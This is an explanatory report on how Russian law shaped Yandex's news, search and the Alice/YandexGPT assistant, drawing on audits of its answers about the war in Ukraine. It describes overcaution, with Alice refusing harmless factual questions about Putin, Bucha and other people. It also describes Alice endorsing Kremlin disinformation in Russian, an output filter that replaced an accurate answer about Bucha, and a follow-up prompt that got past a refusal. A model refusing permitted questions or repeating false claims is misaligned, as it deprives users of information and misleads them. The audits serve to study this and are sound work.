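# Yandex's generative AI under Russian political censorship and content rules

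## How Russian law shaped Yandex's news and search services, up to 2022

Yandex is Russia's largest internet search company. Arkady Volozh and Ilya Segalovich launched its search engine in 1997, and the company later added maps, taxis, music and food delivery. Yandex News, which opened in 2004, gathered articles from other publishers and grouped them by story. Zen was a feed of articles and blog posts that adjusted to each reader's interests. Yandex launched its voice assistant, Alice, in 2017. Alice has run on the company's own large language model, YandexGPT, since May 2023, and Yandex now sells both under the name Alice AI.

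Russian rules on political speech affect all of these services, and lawmakers have tightened them repeatedly since 2012. The rules limited which sites Yandex's search could link to and whose headlines its news service could safely display. Alice raises a newer problem because a language model composes its own sentences, so somebody has to decide in advance what it may write about Vladimir Putin or the war in Ukraine.

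One way to do that is safety tuning. A language model first learns, from a huge body of text, to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further on examples of answers they want and answers they don't, until it declines certain requests and handles delicate ones the way they prefer. Because this training changes the model itself, its refusals vary in wording. Another way is an output filter, a separate program that checks the user's question or the finished answer and can replace the answer with a fixed text. Res Publica's *Yandex* describes a case that researchers caught on video, in which Alice generated an accurate answer about the killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, but a stock line about topics on which it "might be wrong" instantly replaced it. Developers elsewhere use both techniques to stop a model from explaining, say, how to build a bomb, but the same techniques can be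 applied to other topics.

### From links to headlines

Legal pressure on Yandex began with a law of July 2012 that created a national blacklist of websites, which internet providers must block. The list originally targeted child pornography, drugs and the encouragement of suicide. Roskomnadzor, the state regulator for communications and the media, keeps the list and needs no court order to block a site, according to DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users*, a March 2022 investigation by open-source researchers. A 2013 law extended blocking before trial to "extremist" pages and calls for unauthorised protest. By 2014, the authorities were using the list against opposition sites such as Grani.ru and a blog by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation* (Daucé and Loveluck, 2021). Search engines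 could not list blocked sites either, so Yandex removed them from its results.

News was harder to control with a blacklist, because the disputed headlines often came from legal newspapers. Yandex showed five headlines above the search box on its home page, and in 2017 one of its directors estimated that about 20 million people saw them each day. During the annexation of Crimea in 2014, Yandex News displayed Russian and Ukrainian reports of the same events together, and pro-government media accused it of stirring up revolt. Putin's press secretary, Dmitry Peskov, wanted Yandex News to register as a mass media outlet, which would have put it under Roskomnadzor.

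On 10 June 2016 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law on news aggregators by 319 votes to none. *New Aggregators restricted in picking news* (Richter, 2016) reports that the law makes an aggregator with more than one million daily users responsible for the truthfulness of content "essential for the public", except where it reproduces word for word what a media outlet registered in Russia has published. Roskomnadzor can order the aggregator to delete content that this exception doesn't cover. The Moscow Times (2016) reported that the fine for a first offence was 600,000 rubles (about $9,200 at the time) for a company and 100,000 rubles for an individual, and that Yandex had called the bill's requirements excessive and impractical.

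Because of the exemption, Yandex could copy items from registered outlets without risk under this law, but items from anyone else needed checking on a scale that no automatic service could manage. When the law took effect on 1 January 2017, Yandex dropped unregistered outlets from its home page and from the front page of Yandex News. They included the BBC's Russian service, the independent site Mediazona, and Meduza, a Russian-language newspaper based in Riga. Tatyana Isaeva, who had run Yandex News since 2012, had already announced her departure. She said the law had made her job boring, according to Meduza's *The right stuff* (2019).

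### Control without a censor

Wijermars, in *Russia's law 'On News Aggregators'*, says the law created a mechanism of indirect media control. The state already had ways of managing registered media. Once Yandex drew only on those media, its output would lean towards what they chose to cover, even if its algorithm still ranked stories by citation, freshness and informativeness and nobody at the company removed individual articles.

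An early example came within three months, in March 2017, when more than 60,000 people joined anti-corruption protests in 82 cities and the home pages of Yandex and Yandex News showed almost nothing about them. Meduza reported that Yandex admitted a "lag" but denied censorship. Yandex said that its news selection was still automatic and that the new law had left it with fewer sources, which, if true, is how the law was supposed to work.

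In December 2019 the public database of Yandex News listed 7,107 sources, including some that Roskomnadzor had blocked. Daucé and Loveluck then recorded the top headlines on the Yandex home page every two hours through June 2020 and found that all 3,011 items came from 14 outlets. They continued recording until December and found the same 14. They classified each as either state media or a private outlet loyal to the government. An earlier study they cite found that Google News in the United States also favoured a small group of large publishers, but its results included many smaller ones too.

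Registration alone can hardly explain such a short list, and *Toxic assets* (Reiter, 2022), an investigation for Meduza, offers another explanation. Former Yandex employees told Reiter that the home page drew on a "white list" of 15 outlets, which the company had worked out with the presidential administration. They said officials had asked in 2015 for three to five approved sources. Yandex staff negotiated the number up to 15, chose the outlets from the 50 most cited, and began using the list when the aggregator law took effect. Novaya Gazeta and the radio station Ekho Moskvy were both registered and often cited by other media, but neither was on the list. When asked about it, Yandex said that an algorithm chose the top stories from registered media.

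Most of Reiter's sources are anonymous, and Meduza was one of the outlets that lost its place on Yandex. Even so, her account closely matches the audit, since 11 of the 13 outlets her sources named are among the 14 that Daucé and Loveluck recorded. Writing a year before Reiter, Daucé and Loveluck had concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate outright censorship at Yandex News. Together, the audit and the white list suggest that software chose the stories from outlets that people had selected.

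The arrangement did not give officials everything they wanted, because the Yandex News algorithm still promoted whatever the approved outlets were writing about. In August 2019 the newspaper Kommersant, an approved outlet, reported on a Duma member's proposal to ban the sale of certain older cars. More than 350 publications picked up the story, and it rose to the top of Yandex News and stayed there after the Duma had denied it. The speaker of the Duma saw possible "foreign interference" in what was the algorithm's normal operation.

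### The war-speech laws

On 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, parliament passed and Putin signed legislation creating new criminal offences. One covers publicly spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces. Another covers "discrediting" them. According to OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, a first violation of the discrediting rule brings a fine and the next brings criminal prosecution. The penalties have since changed. The Moscow Times (2023) reported proposed amendments that would raise the basic maximum for false information from three years in prison to five. The table combines the terms of March 2022, from *Criminal liability for "false reports" and "harmful calls" expanded* (Richter, 2022), with those of late 2025, from *War censorship laws*, a survey by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA).

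| Offence | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| "Discrediting" the army, first time | Fine of 300,000 to 500,000 rubles | Fine of 30,000 to 50,000 rubles |
| "Discrediting" again within a year | No criminal liability | Up to 3 years in prison in 2022, up to 7 by 2025 |
| "Knowingly false information" about the army | No criminal liability | Up to 3 years in 2022, up to 5 by 2025; 10 to 15 years for grave cases under the 2022 text |

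The middle column follows from a general rule of Russian law that only individuals can be criminally liable, which Carter-Ruck's *Russia Media Law Guide* notes in its discussion of defamation. A fine of 500,000 rubles means little to a company that took in 218 billion rubles in 2020, but its employees can face prison. After Ilya Krasilshchik, the head of Yandex's grocery delivery service, had left Russia, investigators opened a "fake news" case against him over his own post about Bucha.

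### What Yandex showed about the war

On 16 and 17 March 2022, DFRLab used a Russian internet address to compare Yandex's and Google's results for a set of Russian search terms. A Yandex news search for "Ukraine" returned ten results, all from Russian sites with a pro-Russian slant, and two of them repeated the debunked story that the United States was developing bioweapons in Ukraine. For "protests", only one of Yandex's first ten results gave a factual report of the anti-war protests in Russia, while every link on Google's first page dealt with them. A Yandex search for the BBC's site found nothing. Yandex also placed a label above results about the war, warning that material on the internet might be inaccurate.

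The test covered two days and a handful of search terms, so it cannot be used to estimate rates. The news results are its strongest evidence because they differed so widely from Google's, while the image results are weaker. None of the first fifteen pictures for "Ukraine" dated from 2022, which DFRLab took as suppression. But when people complained a few weeks later that a search for Bucha returned pleasant tourist views, Yandex told Reiter that it gave recent pictures low priority in searches for place names because users usually want to see the town. That could also explain the flags and landscapes in the "Ukraine" results. It does not explain why Yandex's reverse image search, which investigators value highly, failed to find a widely used still of Marina Ovsyannikova, the state television editor who had interrupted a live broadcast with an anti-war sign. The index may have been slow to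 update, since a Yandex source told Reiter that image search could not keep up with the news. A block limited to users in Russia would not explain the failure, because DFRLab ran the search from an American IP address.

Yandex News left out unregistered outlets because of the aggregator law, whereas the search engine left out blocked sites because of the blacklist. DFRLab traced the notice about missing links to the aggregator law, but Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022), whose own links Yandex had removed, reported that the company cited the ban on linking to sites in the register of prohibited information. Both rules belong to the same federal law on information, which may be why they were confused.

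### The sale of News and Zen

On 1 March 2022, Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex News, addressed a Facebook post to Yandex's managers in which he called the company "a key element in covering up the war". He wrote that at least 30 million people were looking at a Yandex home page with no war on it. He also told the managers that no Russian law stopped them from putting a Novaya Gazeta article among the top stories. He was right about the text of the aggregator law, since the newspaper was registered.

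Staff then pressed management to take the news off the home page. Yelena Bunina, the chief executive, answered that this would bring "10 minutes of glory", and then everything would go on as before, "only Yandex will be gone". Five people who attended the meeting gave Reiter this account. Others at the company told her they feared nationalisation.

The EU used Gershenzon's accusation when it sanctioned Yandex's deputy chief executive, Tigran Khudaverdyan, on 15 March. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/427* (2022) attributed it to Yandex's "former head of news", and also cited the warning label on searches about Ukraine and Khudaverdyan's presence at a meeting with Putin on the day of the invasion. In June the EU sanctioned Volozh, the founder, for his company's part in "promoting state media and narratives in its search results" and removing content about the war, according to The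 Moscow Times' *Yandex Founder, CEO Resigns After Being Hit By EU Sanctions* (2022). Volozh resigned the same day, and the board called the decision to sanction him "wholly unjust" in a statement from Yandex (2022). Khudaverdyan appealed, but the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed his appeal because he was a leading businessperson in a sector that earns the Russian state substantial revenue, according to its announcement, *War in Ukraine* (2026). In his case, at least, no court has had to decide whether the charge about news was fair.

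By then Yandex was already leaving the news business. On 28 April it announced that it would sell News and Zen to VK, the owner of Russia's largest social network. A binding agreement followed on 23 August, and Yandex (2022) set out the terms that day. VK would get both services, their brands and technology, and the yandex.ru home page, which would become dzen.ru. In exchange, Yandex would get all of Delivery Club, a food delivery company, and neither side would pay cash. Yandex's own home page would move to ya.ru, a plain search page. VK (2022) added that dzen.ru would keep a Yandex search bar. The competition authority approved the exchange on 30 August, and Yandex (2022) announced on 12 September that it had completed the deal.

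Yandex described the sale as a "strategic exit" from media, apart from entertainment streaming, to concentrate on search, advertising, transport and other technology. But a source close to the company told Reuters, "We are buying our freedom," and expected the business to become "practically completely depoliticized" (*Russia tightens media grip as Yandex sells homepage, news to rival VK*, Reuters report in Daily Sabah, 2022). One manager told Reiter that Yandex had been "gladly forced" to sell. Yandex's press office dated the first talks to late 2021, but sources close to both companies said nobody had discussed a sale before the war.

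Reuters called the new owner, VK, a state-controlled firm and expected the sale to limit access to independent media still further. VK's chief executive, Vladimir Kiriyenko, is the son of Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff to Putin. Gershenzon had told Yandex to change its news service or, failing that, to shut it down. The sale did neither, and the top five continued under another company's name.

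### What the sale left behind

After leaving the news business, Yandex still held about 62% of the Russian search market, by its own count, and still had to meet every duty attached to the blacklist. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that in April 2022 Yandex had stopped showing results for Facebook, Instagram, Meduza, Deutsche Welle and other blocked sites. Those sites remained excluded after it left the news business.

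Yandex also kept its assistant, Alice. The August announcement that disposed of News introduced an Android app called Yandex with Alice, built around search. Nine months later, Yandex began running Alice on YandexGPT, which brought back some of the legal risk it had shed with News. Under the aggregator law, Yandex News could avoid liability by copying registered outlets word for word. An assistant that composes its own answers has no outlet to copy, and whatever it writes about the army appears in Yandex's name. How the war-speech laws would apply to such an answer is far from clear, because both offences, as Richter quotes them, depend on intent ("knowingly false", "aimed at discrediting"), and no employee wrote the sentence. But the company's own staff would be the ones in court if the question were tested, and they lose very little by having Alice refuse to answer.

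## 2023 and 2024: YandexGPT avoids questions and officials object

### Alice before language models

Users began asking Alice political questions as soon as Yandex launched it on 10 October 2017. One asked when Putin would leave office, and Alice replied, "Never, obviously." The independent television channel Dozhd asked whom Crimea belonged to, and Alice replied, "It's yours." Global Voices' *Russians Are Receiving Some Uncanny Answers From Alisa* (2017) collected these replies in the first week. Yandex's chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, had shown the app to Putin a month before the launch and said then that nobody had programmed its answers in advance and that it could answer the same question in different ways.

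Two weeks after the launch, a Facebook user found that Alice "felt positively" about the Stalinist repressions of the 1930s. The Telegraph reported that Alice also told people to oppose gay marriage and put up with domestic violence. Yandex conceded that Alice had offended users "in a few cases". It said it reviewed all feedback and made changes so that flagged replies "won't appear again", according to EWDN's *After praising stalinism, Yandex's AI assistant takes on Putin*.

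Alice embarrassed Yandex again in August 2018. When users asked why Putin lies, it replied that he knew no other way and had become president by accident. When they asked why he was a thief, it cited rumours of a $300 billion fortune. By the morning of 6 August, according to Meduza's *A Russian-speaking virtual assistant briefly rips into Vladimir Putin* (2018), it had stopped answering questions about him and instead offered a web search or a line such as "There's no point in getting into this, trust me." Yandex did not respond to Meduza's calls, so the cause is unconfirmed, but a sudden change across one subject looks like the review the company had described the year before. Fear of a slander case could explain why Alice dropped the answer about theft, but it explains less well why Alice also dodged the question "Putin or Navalny?", which accuses nobody.

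Removing flagged replies works only if the same replies recur, but a language model can generate a reply with the same meaning in words that nobody has flagged yet.

### YandexGPT reaches Alice

Yandex added YandexGPT to Alice on 17 May 2023 as a test feature, which users switched on by saying "Alice, let's get creative!" The company said it had trained the model first on texts its search technology had selected as useful, then on hundreds of thousands of well-written answers from crowdworkers and a team of "AI trainers". Safety tuning usually happens in that second stage. Yandex warned of occasional factual errors but did not list any subjects the model would avoid.

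Dubow (2023) reported in *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* that by November, Alice and GigaChat, a rival chatbot from the state-controlled bank Sber, were both refusing to say what had caused the "Special Military Operation", the official name for the war. They also refused to answer a much milder question about what Russia was doing to promote AI research. Dubow's explanation is that a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a developer who fears one bad answer has to block everything that might lead to it. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't say how often he asked. Such over-blocking would also account for much of what annoyed officials six months later.

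Officials had already complained about image generators. In spring 2023 Sergei Mironov, a party leader in the Duma, wrote to the prosecutor general about Sber's Kandinsky 2.1, which drew American and Ukrainian flags correctly but never the Russian one. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, later said that prosecutors had summoned Sber and Yandex, which had just released its own image generator, and advised them to "be more careful". After that, Kandinsky stopped generating state symbols and returned a ready-made picture instead. This account comes from *The head of the Human Rights Council criticized "Alice" and "Marusya"* (2024), a translated news report that a blog reposted without naming the original outlet, so it deserves some caution. According to the Finnish news site MTV Uutiset, the Russian business outlet RBC also reported earlier official complaints that language models were not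 patriotic enough.

In April 2024 Yandex moved all of Alice to the third version of YandexGPT, so users no longer needed a special phrase to use it. The company said Alice could now handle 95% of queries, up from 60%, and reported a monthly audience of 66 million people. It also promoted the paid version as a "virtual nanny" for children and promised that Alice "handles sensitive topics with care", but did not specify the topics or explain how Alice would handle them. The upgrade may explain why the trouble came when it did, since refusals would have stood out more once the model handled nearly everything.

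### May 2024

In mid-May, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, complained on Telegram that Yandex's chatbot had avoided his questions. It would not tell him when the United States had passed a law allowing the seizure of Russian assets, or where to find a monument to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose name Russian officials use when they call the government in Kyiv fascist. According to The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*, it replied, "I'm still just learning and I don't want to look stupid." He then asked for the distance from Kyiv to Belgorod, a Russian city that Ukrainian forces often shell. The chatbot answered 429 km but avoided the question when he repeated it, and he called it a "terrible coward".

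Answering these questions did not require criticizing the army. True answers about Bandera monuments or American asset seizures would, if anything, have suited Medvedev. Yandex seems to have avoided whole subjects rather than particular opinions, presumably because software can more easily detect that a question concerns Ukraine than judge whether an answer is lawful. Alternatively, the model may have failed to answer the question about assets because it had not learned of the law, which Congress had passed only in April.

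The differing responses to the distance question are harder to explain. A filter that looked only for certain words in the question would have blocked it both times. Random variation in the model could produce one answer and one refusal, as could a filter that considers the rest of the conversation. GigaChat appears to have had a filter of the latter kind by January 2025, when it told a journalist that sensitive topics had come up repeatedly and to try again in an hour, according to Meduza's *Certain topics are temporarily restricted* (2025).

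Medvedev added that the evasions undermined trust in Yandex and gave grounds to regard its current managers as "foreign agents". According to The Bell, the authorities can apply this label to anyone who criticises the Kremlin or the war, or who opposes Moscow's policies in other ways. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ex-president calls for stepping up repression against so-called 'foreign agents'* gives the criterion as foreign funding in any amount, but that was the older rule. Since December 2022, "foreign influence" has been enough. People with the label must put a disclaimer on everything they publish, file regular financial statements and undergo annual audits. They cannot run for election or publish advertising.

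Ignoring these duties can lead to prison. Mediazona (2025), an independent Russian news site, reports that in November 2025 the interviewer Yuri Dud became the first person sentenced to prison for this. The court gave him one year and ten months in absentia over three Telegram posts without the disclaimer. Medvedev could not impose the label himself, since the Justice Ministry keeps the register, and he added "God forbid" when he raised the idea. But the label would seriously handicap the managers of a company that sells advertising. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, called Medvedev's post a threat in a summary that Kyiv Post carried.

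On 27 May Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, which advises Putin, took up the complaint at a round table in St Petersburg. Neither Alice nor VK's assistant, Marusya, answered the questions "Who does Donbas belong to?" and "What happened in Bucha?" Russia declared Donbas, the eastern Ukrainian region made up of Donetsk and Luhansk, part of its territory in 2022. Fadeyev said that he had expected "harsh" propaganda from ChatGPT but found that it gave one side's opinion and then the other's. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* quotes him as saying, "It's vague, but there's an answer." According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*, he denied that the issue was censorship and called it "a fundamental ideological question". Both newspapers and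 the reposted report took their accounts from the business daily Kommersant, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, was present and replied that the refusals had no ideological motive. He explained that a neural network imitates the texts it was trained on and chooses words partly at random, so two answers to the same question can have radically different meanings. He said that Yandex does not edit the answers, and that a mistake is "not scary" on some subjects but could bring criminal liability on others. "Avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now," he said, because a bad answer would most likely have got the service banned.

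The two parts of this reply are hard to reconcile. If Alice merely imitated what people write, it would sometimes answer the question about Bucha. For it to avoid the question reliably, someone must have decided that it should, then used safety tuning or an output filter. Krainov more or less admits this decision when he defends avoidance as "the best thing we can do". The statement that Yandex does not edit answers can still be true in a narrow sense, since an output filter replaces an answer without editing it.

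Igor Ashmanov, another council member, objected to Krainov's reply for a different reason. He pointed out that the companies marketed both assistants as companions for children, and he saw no sense in telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it an American and Ukrainian fake. "The child should have one answer," he said, and he thought the same of teenagers learning history. Fadeyev had just praised ChatGPT for giving competing accounts, so Yandex could not have satisfied both men with the same answer.

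### What Alice could have said about Bucha

Yandex had four courses open to it: a factual answer, the official version, both versions, or silence.

A factual answer would report that Russian soldiers killed civilians in the town. Investigators had already opened a criminal case against a former Yandex manager over his post on the subject, so the company knew how they might treat such a sentence. It also had to consider informers. *The dark underbelly of a nation at war* (Konstantinova, 2023) cites a Roskomnadzor figure of more than 145,000 denunciations in the first six months of the war, nearly half of them about "illegal information". That category includes supposed fakes about the army, and calling the "special military operation" a war could be enough to qualify. Alice had 66 million monthly users, so any bad answer was likely to reach somebody willing to report it.

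Repeating the official version, that the killings were staged, carried the least risk of prosecution in Russia. But because of the randomness Krainov described, a model trained to repeat it would sometimes garble or contradict it. A fixed text would solve that problem, as the ready-made picture did for Kandinsky, but Yandex would then have published a denial of the massacre in its own name, two years after the EU sanctioned two of its executives partly over the company's treatment of war news. A denial could also have driven away users who knew better, though nobody has measured how many.

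An answer that gave both versions would still include the statement that the law punishes, and attributing it to someone else offers little protection. Konstantinova lists reposts of independent media articles among the "fakes" that people denounced, and writes that denunciations often ended in fines and even prison. ChatGPT could present both sides to Fadeyev because OpenAI has no staff in Russia for prosecutors to charge. Fadeyev did not offer Yandex immunity for doing the same, and it isn't clear that he could have.

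Refusing to answer breaks neither of the war-speech laws, since both punish statements. It was clearly the safest course legally, and before 2024 its main drawback was a worse product. By May 2024 it was also a political problem, because officials who wanted Alice to support Russia's position took each refusal as a lack of loyalty. The Bell's *Russian "Trolls" turn to Western AI for their disinformation campaigns* reports that Russian groups were using OpenAI's models to write propaganda about the war, and attributes this to the refusals of Russian chatbots. The refusals can be only part of the reason, because the groups were writing largely in English, French, German, Italian and Polish, and might have preferred an American model for those languages anyway.

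Krainov's choice still looks sensible after Medvedev's threat. Officials might never have pursued a foreign-agent label for Yandex's managers, but the law already set prison terms for "false information", and one recorded answer might have been enough to start a case. Officials also disagreed about what they wanted instead, so a different choice would have exposed Yandex to a definite legal risk while pleasing only some of its critics.

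### The sale to Russian investors

Yandex was being sold when Medvedev posted his warning. The war had split its leadership within five months, according to The Bell's *How the war divided Arkady Volozh and the Yandex management*. Some senior managers stayed in Moscow to save the company, while others left because they saw no future for it. In February 2024 Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent company, agreed to sell the Russian business for 475 billion rubles (about $5.2 billion) in cash and Yandex N.V. shares. The buyers were Russian investors, including Yandex's managers in Russia. The Bell reported that half of the investors had ties to major Russian oil and gas companies. The first stage of the sale closed in May, a few days before Medvedev's post, and the last in July.

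The Bell read his complaint as a message to these managers and investors that having stayed in Russia might no longer protect them. After the sale, the Russian business also had one less reason to avoid repeating the official version, because it no longer had a Dutch parent or foreign shareholders.

But Alice was already avoiding questions about the war before the sale, and it continued to do so afterward. Dubow described the avoidance in November 2023, under the old owners, and Krainov defended it about ten days after the first stage of the sale closed. In January 2025, journalists from the independent outlet Holod asked YandexGPT who had started the war and how Alexei Navalny had died. Meduza reports that both questions got the same reply, which said that many sites had information on the topic and pointed the journalists to Yandex's search results. These accounts cover only three points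 in time and involve different questions, so they could easily miss a change in how often Alice refused or in what it said when it did answer. It is unknown what instructions, if any, the new owners gave about content.

The reply to Holod resembles Alice's 2018 reply to questions about Putin, which also offered to search the web. The offer is of limited help because many sites that report on Bucha and Navalny are on the blacklist and therefore missing from Yandex's results.

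## 2025 and 2026: what tests of YandexGPT and Alice found

Holod's journalists put the same two questions, in Russian, to DeepSeek, a newly released Chinese chatbot, and it answered both. It answered the question about the war with a chronology that began with the Kyiv protests of 2013. It added that Ukraine and most other countries held Russia responsible for starting the war, while Russia claimed to be responding to threats from Ukraine and NATO. It first replied that Navalny was alive, because its training data ended before his death. Once Holod supplied the date, it gave the prison service's account of a cardiac arrest and the accusations against the Russian authorities. Since a chatbot of early 2025 could evidently handle both questions, their difficulty does not explain YandexGPT's silence.

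DeepSeek was evasive about China instead. According to Meduza, it refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 in five languages, including Chinese and English, but answered in Russian and Arabic. Meduza also tested GigaChat, which refused to answer questions about the war, Navalny and Tiananmen. But when Meduza asked about the "Tank Man" photograph without naming the square, GigaChat named it and described the army's violence there. This suggests that its filter checks questions but not answers. Meduza called the test "by no means scientific" and published only two replies from YandexGPT.

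Thomas Kent, a Columbia University professor, asked Alice about political propaganda in Russia and got a different stock reply, "There are topics where I might be wrong. I'd better keep quiet," according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Alice,’ Russia’s AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions*. Alice also declined to answer when Kent asked whether Putin was a dictator, but when asked again, it reportedly said that he had been "openly trying to intimidate opposition".

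### The Ghent University study

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 14 models refused to talk about 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists and other political figures. The researchers prompted each model with "Tell me about" followed by a name, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals. The researchers set aside another 8.8% as hallucinations because the answers didn't match the person's Wikipedia article. They queried the Yandex model, YandexGPT 4 Lite, directly rather than through Alice.

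The researchers sorted the refusals into three types. In an error refusal, the service returns an error message instead of an answer. In a canned refusal, it returns the same text, word for word, to many different questions. Both types suggest a filter separate from the model. All other refusals are generated, meaning that the model words them itself. To find these, the researchers had a second language model compare each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary and mark those that declined to answer or only pointed to another source.

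YandexGPT and GigaChat both had "very high" refusal rates in Russian, and both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Both also gave canned refusals, which only one other model did, and rarely. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the then US president, YandexGPT gave the same search-page reply that Holod had received about the war and Navalny. The two tests probably ran into the same filter, which covered more than the war.

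YandexGPT also produced many generated refusals, which are harder to interpret. Noels and colleagues found that some of them were statements that the model did not recognize the person. A lack of knowledge could explain why YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, where Russian law gives Yandex no obvious reason for extra caution. It is a poor explanation for the refusals in Russian about people from Russia, since Russian is presumably the model's strongest language. But the "born in Russia" category combines Kremlin officials with their opponents, so its refusal rate doesn't show which of them YandexGPT avoided.

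Noels and colleagues also looked for what they call soft censorship, where a model answers but leaves something out. They used another model to classify whether each description credited or blamed the person under three sets of norms: the UN's development goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a list of international crimes such as genocide and corruption. They counted an omission when a model failed to mention something, such as a war crime, that at least 80% of the models describing that person mentioned.

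YandexGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to omit the most. But these three also wrote the shortest answers, averaging between 1,000 and 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), against almost 2,900 for DeepSeek. The researchers didn't control for length, and a short biography leaves things out even when no one intends it to. They also warn that a mostly Western panel may exaggerate the omissions of other models, because the panel's answers determine what counts as complete. The 80% threshold limits this problem somewhat, because Western models made up less than two thirds of the panel and could not form a consensus alone unless enough of the others had refused or hallucinated.

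The soft measure is therefore weak evidence about Yandex in particular, while the refusals are much stronger evidence. Neither measure tests intent, and the researchers say they use "censorship" loosely, without requiring it to be deliberate.

### The Policy Genome audit

In an EU-funded study published in January 2026, Ihor Samokhodskyi, the founder of Policy Genome, tested whether chatbots would repeat particular false claims about the war in Ukraine. He asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice seven questions, each tied to a Russian disinformation narrative. The questions included who provoked the war, whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre and whether it had hosted secret bioweapons laboratories. He asked each one in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and got 126 answers in total.

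In Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's claims in 86% of its answers and never refused. In English, it refused 86% of the same questions (Samokhodskyi, 2026, *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*). In Ukrainian, it mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to *Russia's war in Ukraine*, Nilsson-Julien's report for Euronews. The four Western chatbots never endorsed the claims outright, though 5% to 19% of their answers presented an established fact as a matter of perspective.

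With seven questions per language, 86% means six out of seven. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 99.6%, so the result is compatible with Alice endorsing such claims in Russian less than half the time or nearly always. The interval assumes that the questions are a random sample of a larger set, but Samokhodskyi chose them because they concern known propaganda themes. The figure therefore can't be applied to everything people ask Alice about the war.

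The difference between languages is more certain than either percentage. Alice refused six questions in English that it answered in Russian, but never the reverse. If language made no difference, the chance of all six differing in the same direction would be 1 in 32.

Samokhodskyi wrote on the method page of his audit, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, that the goal was "not to prove intent or infer causality". He has since gone further. In February he described one of Alice's refusals as "deliberate, real-time censorship", and in *I tested Russia's AI*, an opinion piece for the Kyiv Independent, he calls the Russian answers "an information weapon". His percentages can't support the weapon claim, because a model could repeat official claims without anyone having trained it to. The censorship claim is based instead on the screen recording of Alice's answer about Bucha.

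### The overwritten answer

Samokhodskyi made the recording after asking Alice in English whether the massacre was staged. The accurate answer, which blamed Russian forces, stayed on the screen for a few seconds before the refusal replaced it. A language model generates text one piece at a time and cannot erase what is already on the user's screen, so an output filter must have removed the answer. One recording is enough to establish that such a filter existed, however few questions the audit asked. The refusal closely matches the one Kent got, as a stock line would.

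Somebody built the filter and decided what would trigger it, so the censorship was deliberate in that sense. But the recording doesn't show what the trigger was. The filter may block answers that blame Russian soldiers, or it may block any answer that mentions Bucha, true or false. Samokhodskyi's Russian results suggest the former, because Alice's claims that the massacre was staged reached the user. That inference holds only if the filter also covers Russian. A more direct test would be to ask Alice in English to state the official version and see whether the filter blocks the answer.

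The recording is weaker evidence about the model than about the filter in front of it. "The system knows the truth," Samokhodskyi wrote, and the model produced an accurate answer in English on that occasion. But it might have answered differently on the next attempt or in Russian, and it might have taken the answer from a web page it had just looked up rather than from its training. It is also unclear whether Yandex had used safety tuning on the subject as well as the filter. If it had, the tuning failed this time and the filter caught the result.

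### Nine questions in July 2026

Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) describes a test that the Harvard-based project ran on 21 July. Its staff put nine questions in English to free versions of Alice, Claude, DeepSeek, the French chatbot Mistral and the Ukrainian chatbot Lapathoniia. Alice declined to answer who started the war, who was responsible for starting it, and who was responsible for its continuing. Some of its six other answers departed sharply from the official Russian line. Asked whether this was a war or a special military operation, Alice replied, "It is a war," and added that legal analysis had characterised the use of force as an act of aggression. Asked who was winning, it described a stalemate and cited The Economist and DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front line.

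Alice first refused in Russian, although the question was in English. This too suggests a fixed text, since a model that generates its own refusals would normally write them in the user's language. The staff then prompted Alice to respond in English, and it answered "Russia" instead of translating the refusal. A filter that checks only the latest message, or only the latest answer, could easily miss this, because neither "in English" nor "Russia" is sensitive on its own.

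Subjects other than the war still produce refusals. Anna Ryzhova, a University of Passau researcher who studies how language models are adapted to Russian propaganda, found that GigaChat and Alice both refuse even innocent questions about Putin. She discussed this in Meduza's podcast *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), after publishing an article called "Two Faces of Russia's AI Strategy" in October. One of her examples, whether Putin is a good leader, asks for an opinion that a chatbot might reasonably decline to give about any politician. Refusing harmless factual questions is harder to defend as neutrality, and suggests that Putin's name alone may be enough to trigger a refusal.

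### Why the results differ

The results seem to conflict, especially on Russian. In the Ghent study, YandexGPT refused more often in Russian than in most other languages, but Alice refused nothing in Russian in the Policy Genome audit.

| Test | Product | Language | Questions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holod, January 2025 | YandexGPT | Russian | The war and Navalny's death | Both |
| Ghent University, April 2025 | YandexGPT 4 Lite | Russian and others | "Tell me about" 2,371 people | Very frequent in Russian |
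| Policy Genome, January 2026 | Alice | Russian | Seven propaganda narratives | 0 of 7 |
| Policy Genome, January 2026 | Alice | English | The same seven | 6 of 7 |
| Harvard project, July 2026 | Alice | English | Nine on the war | 3 of 9 |

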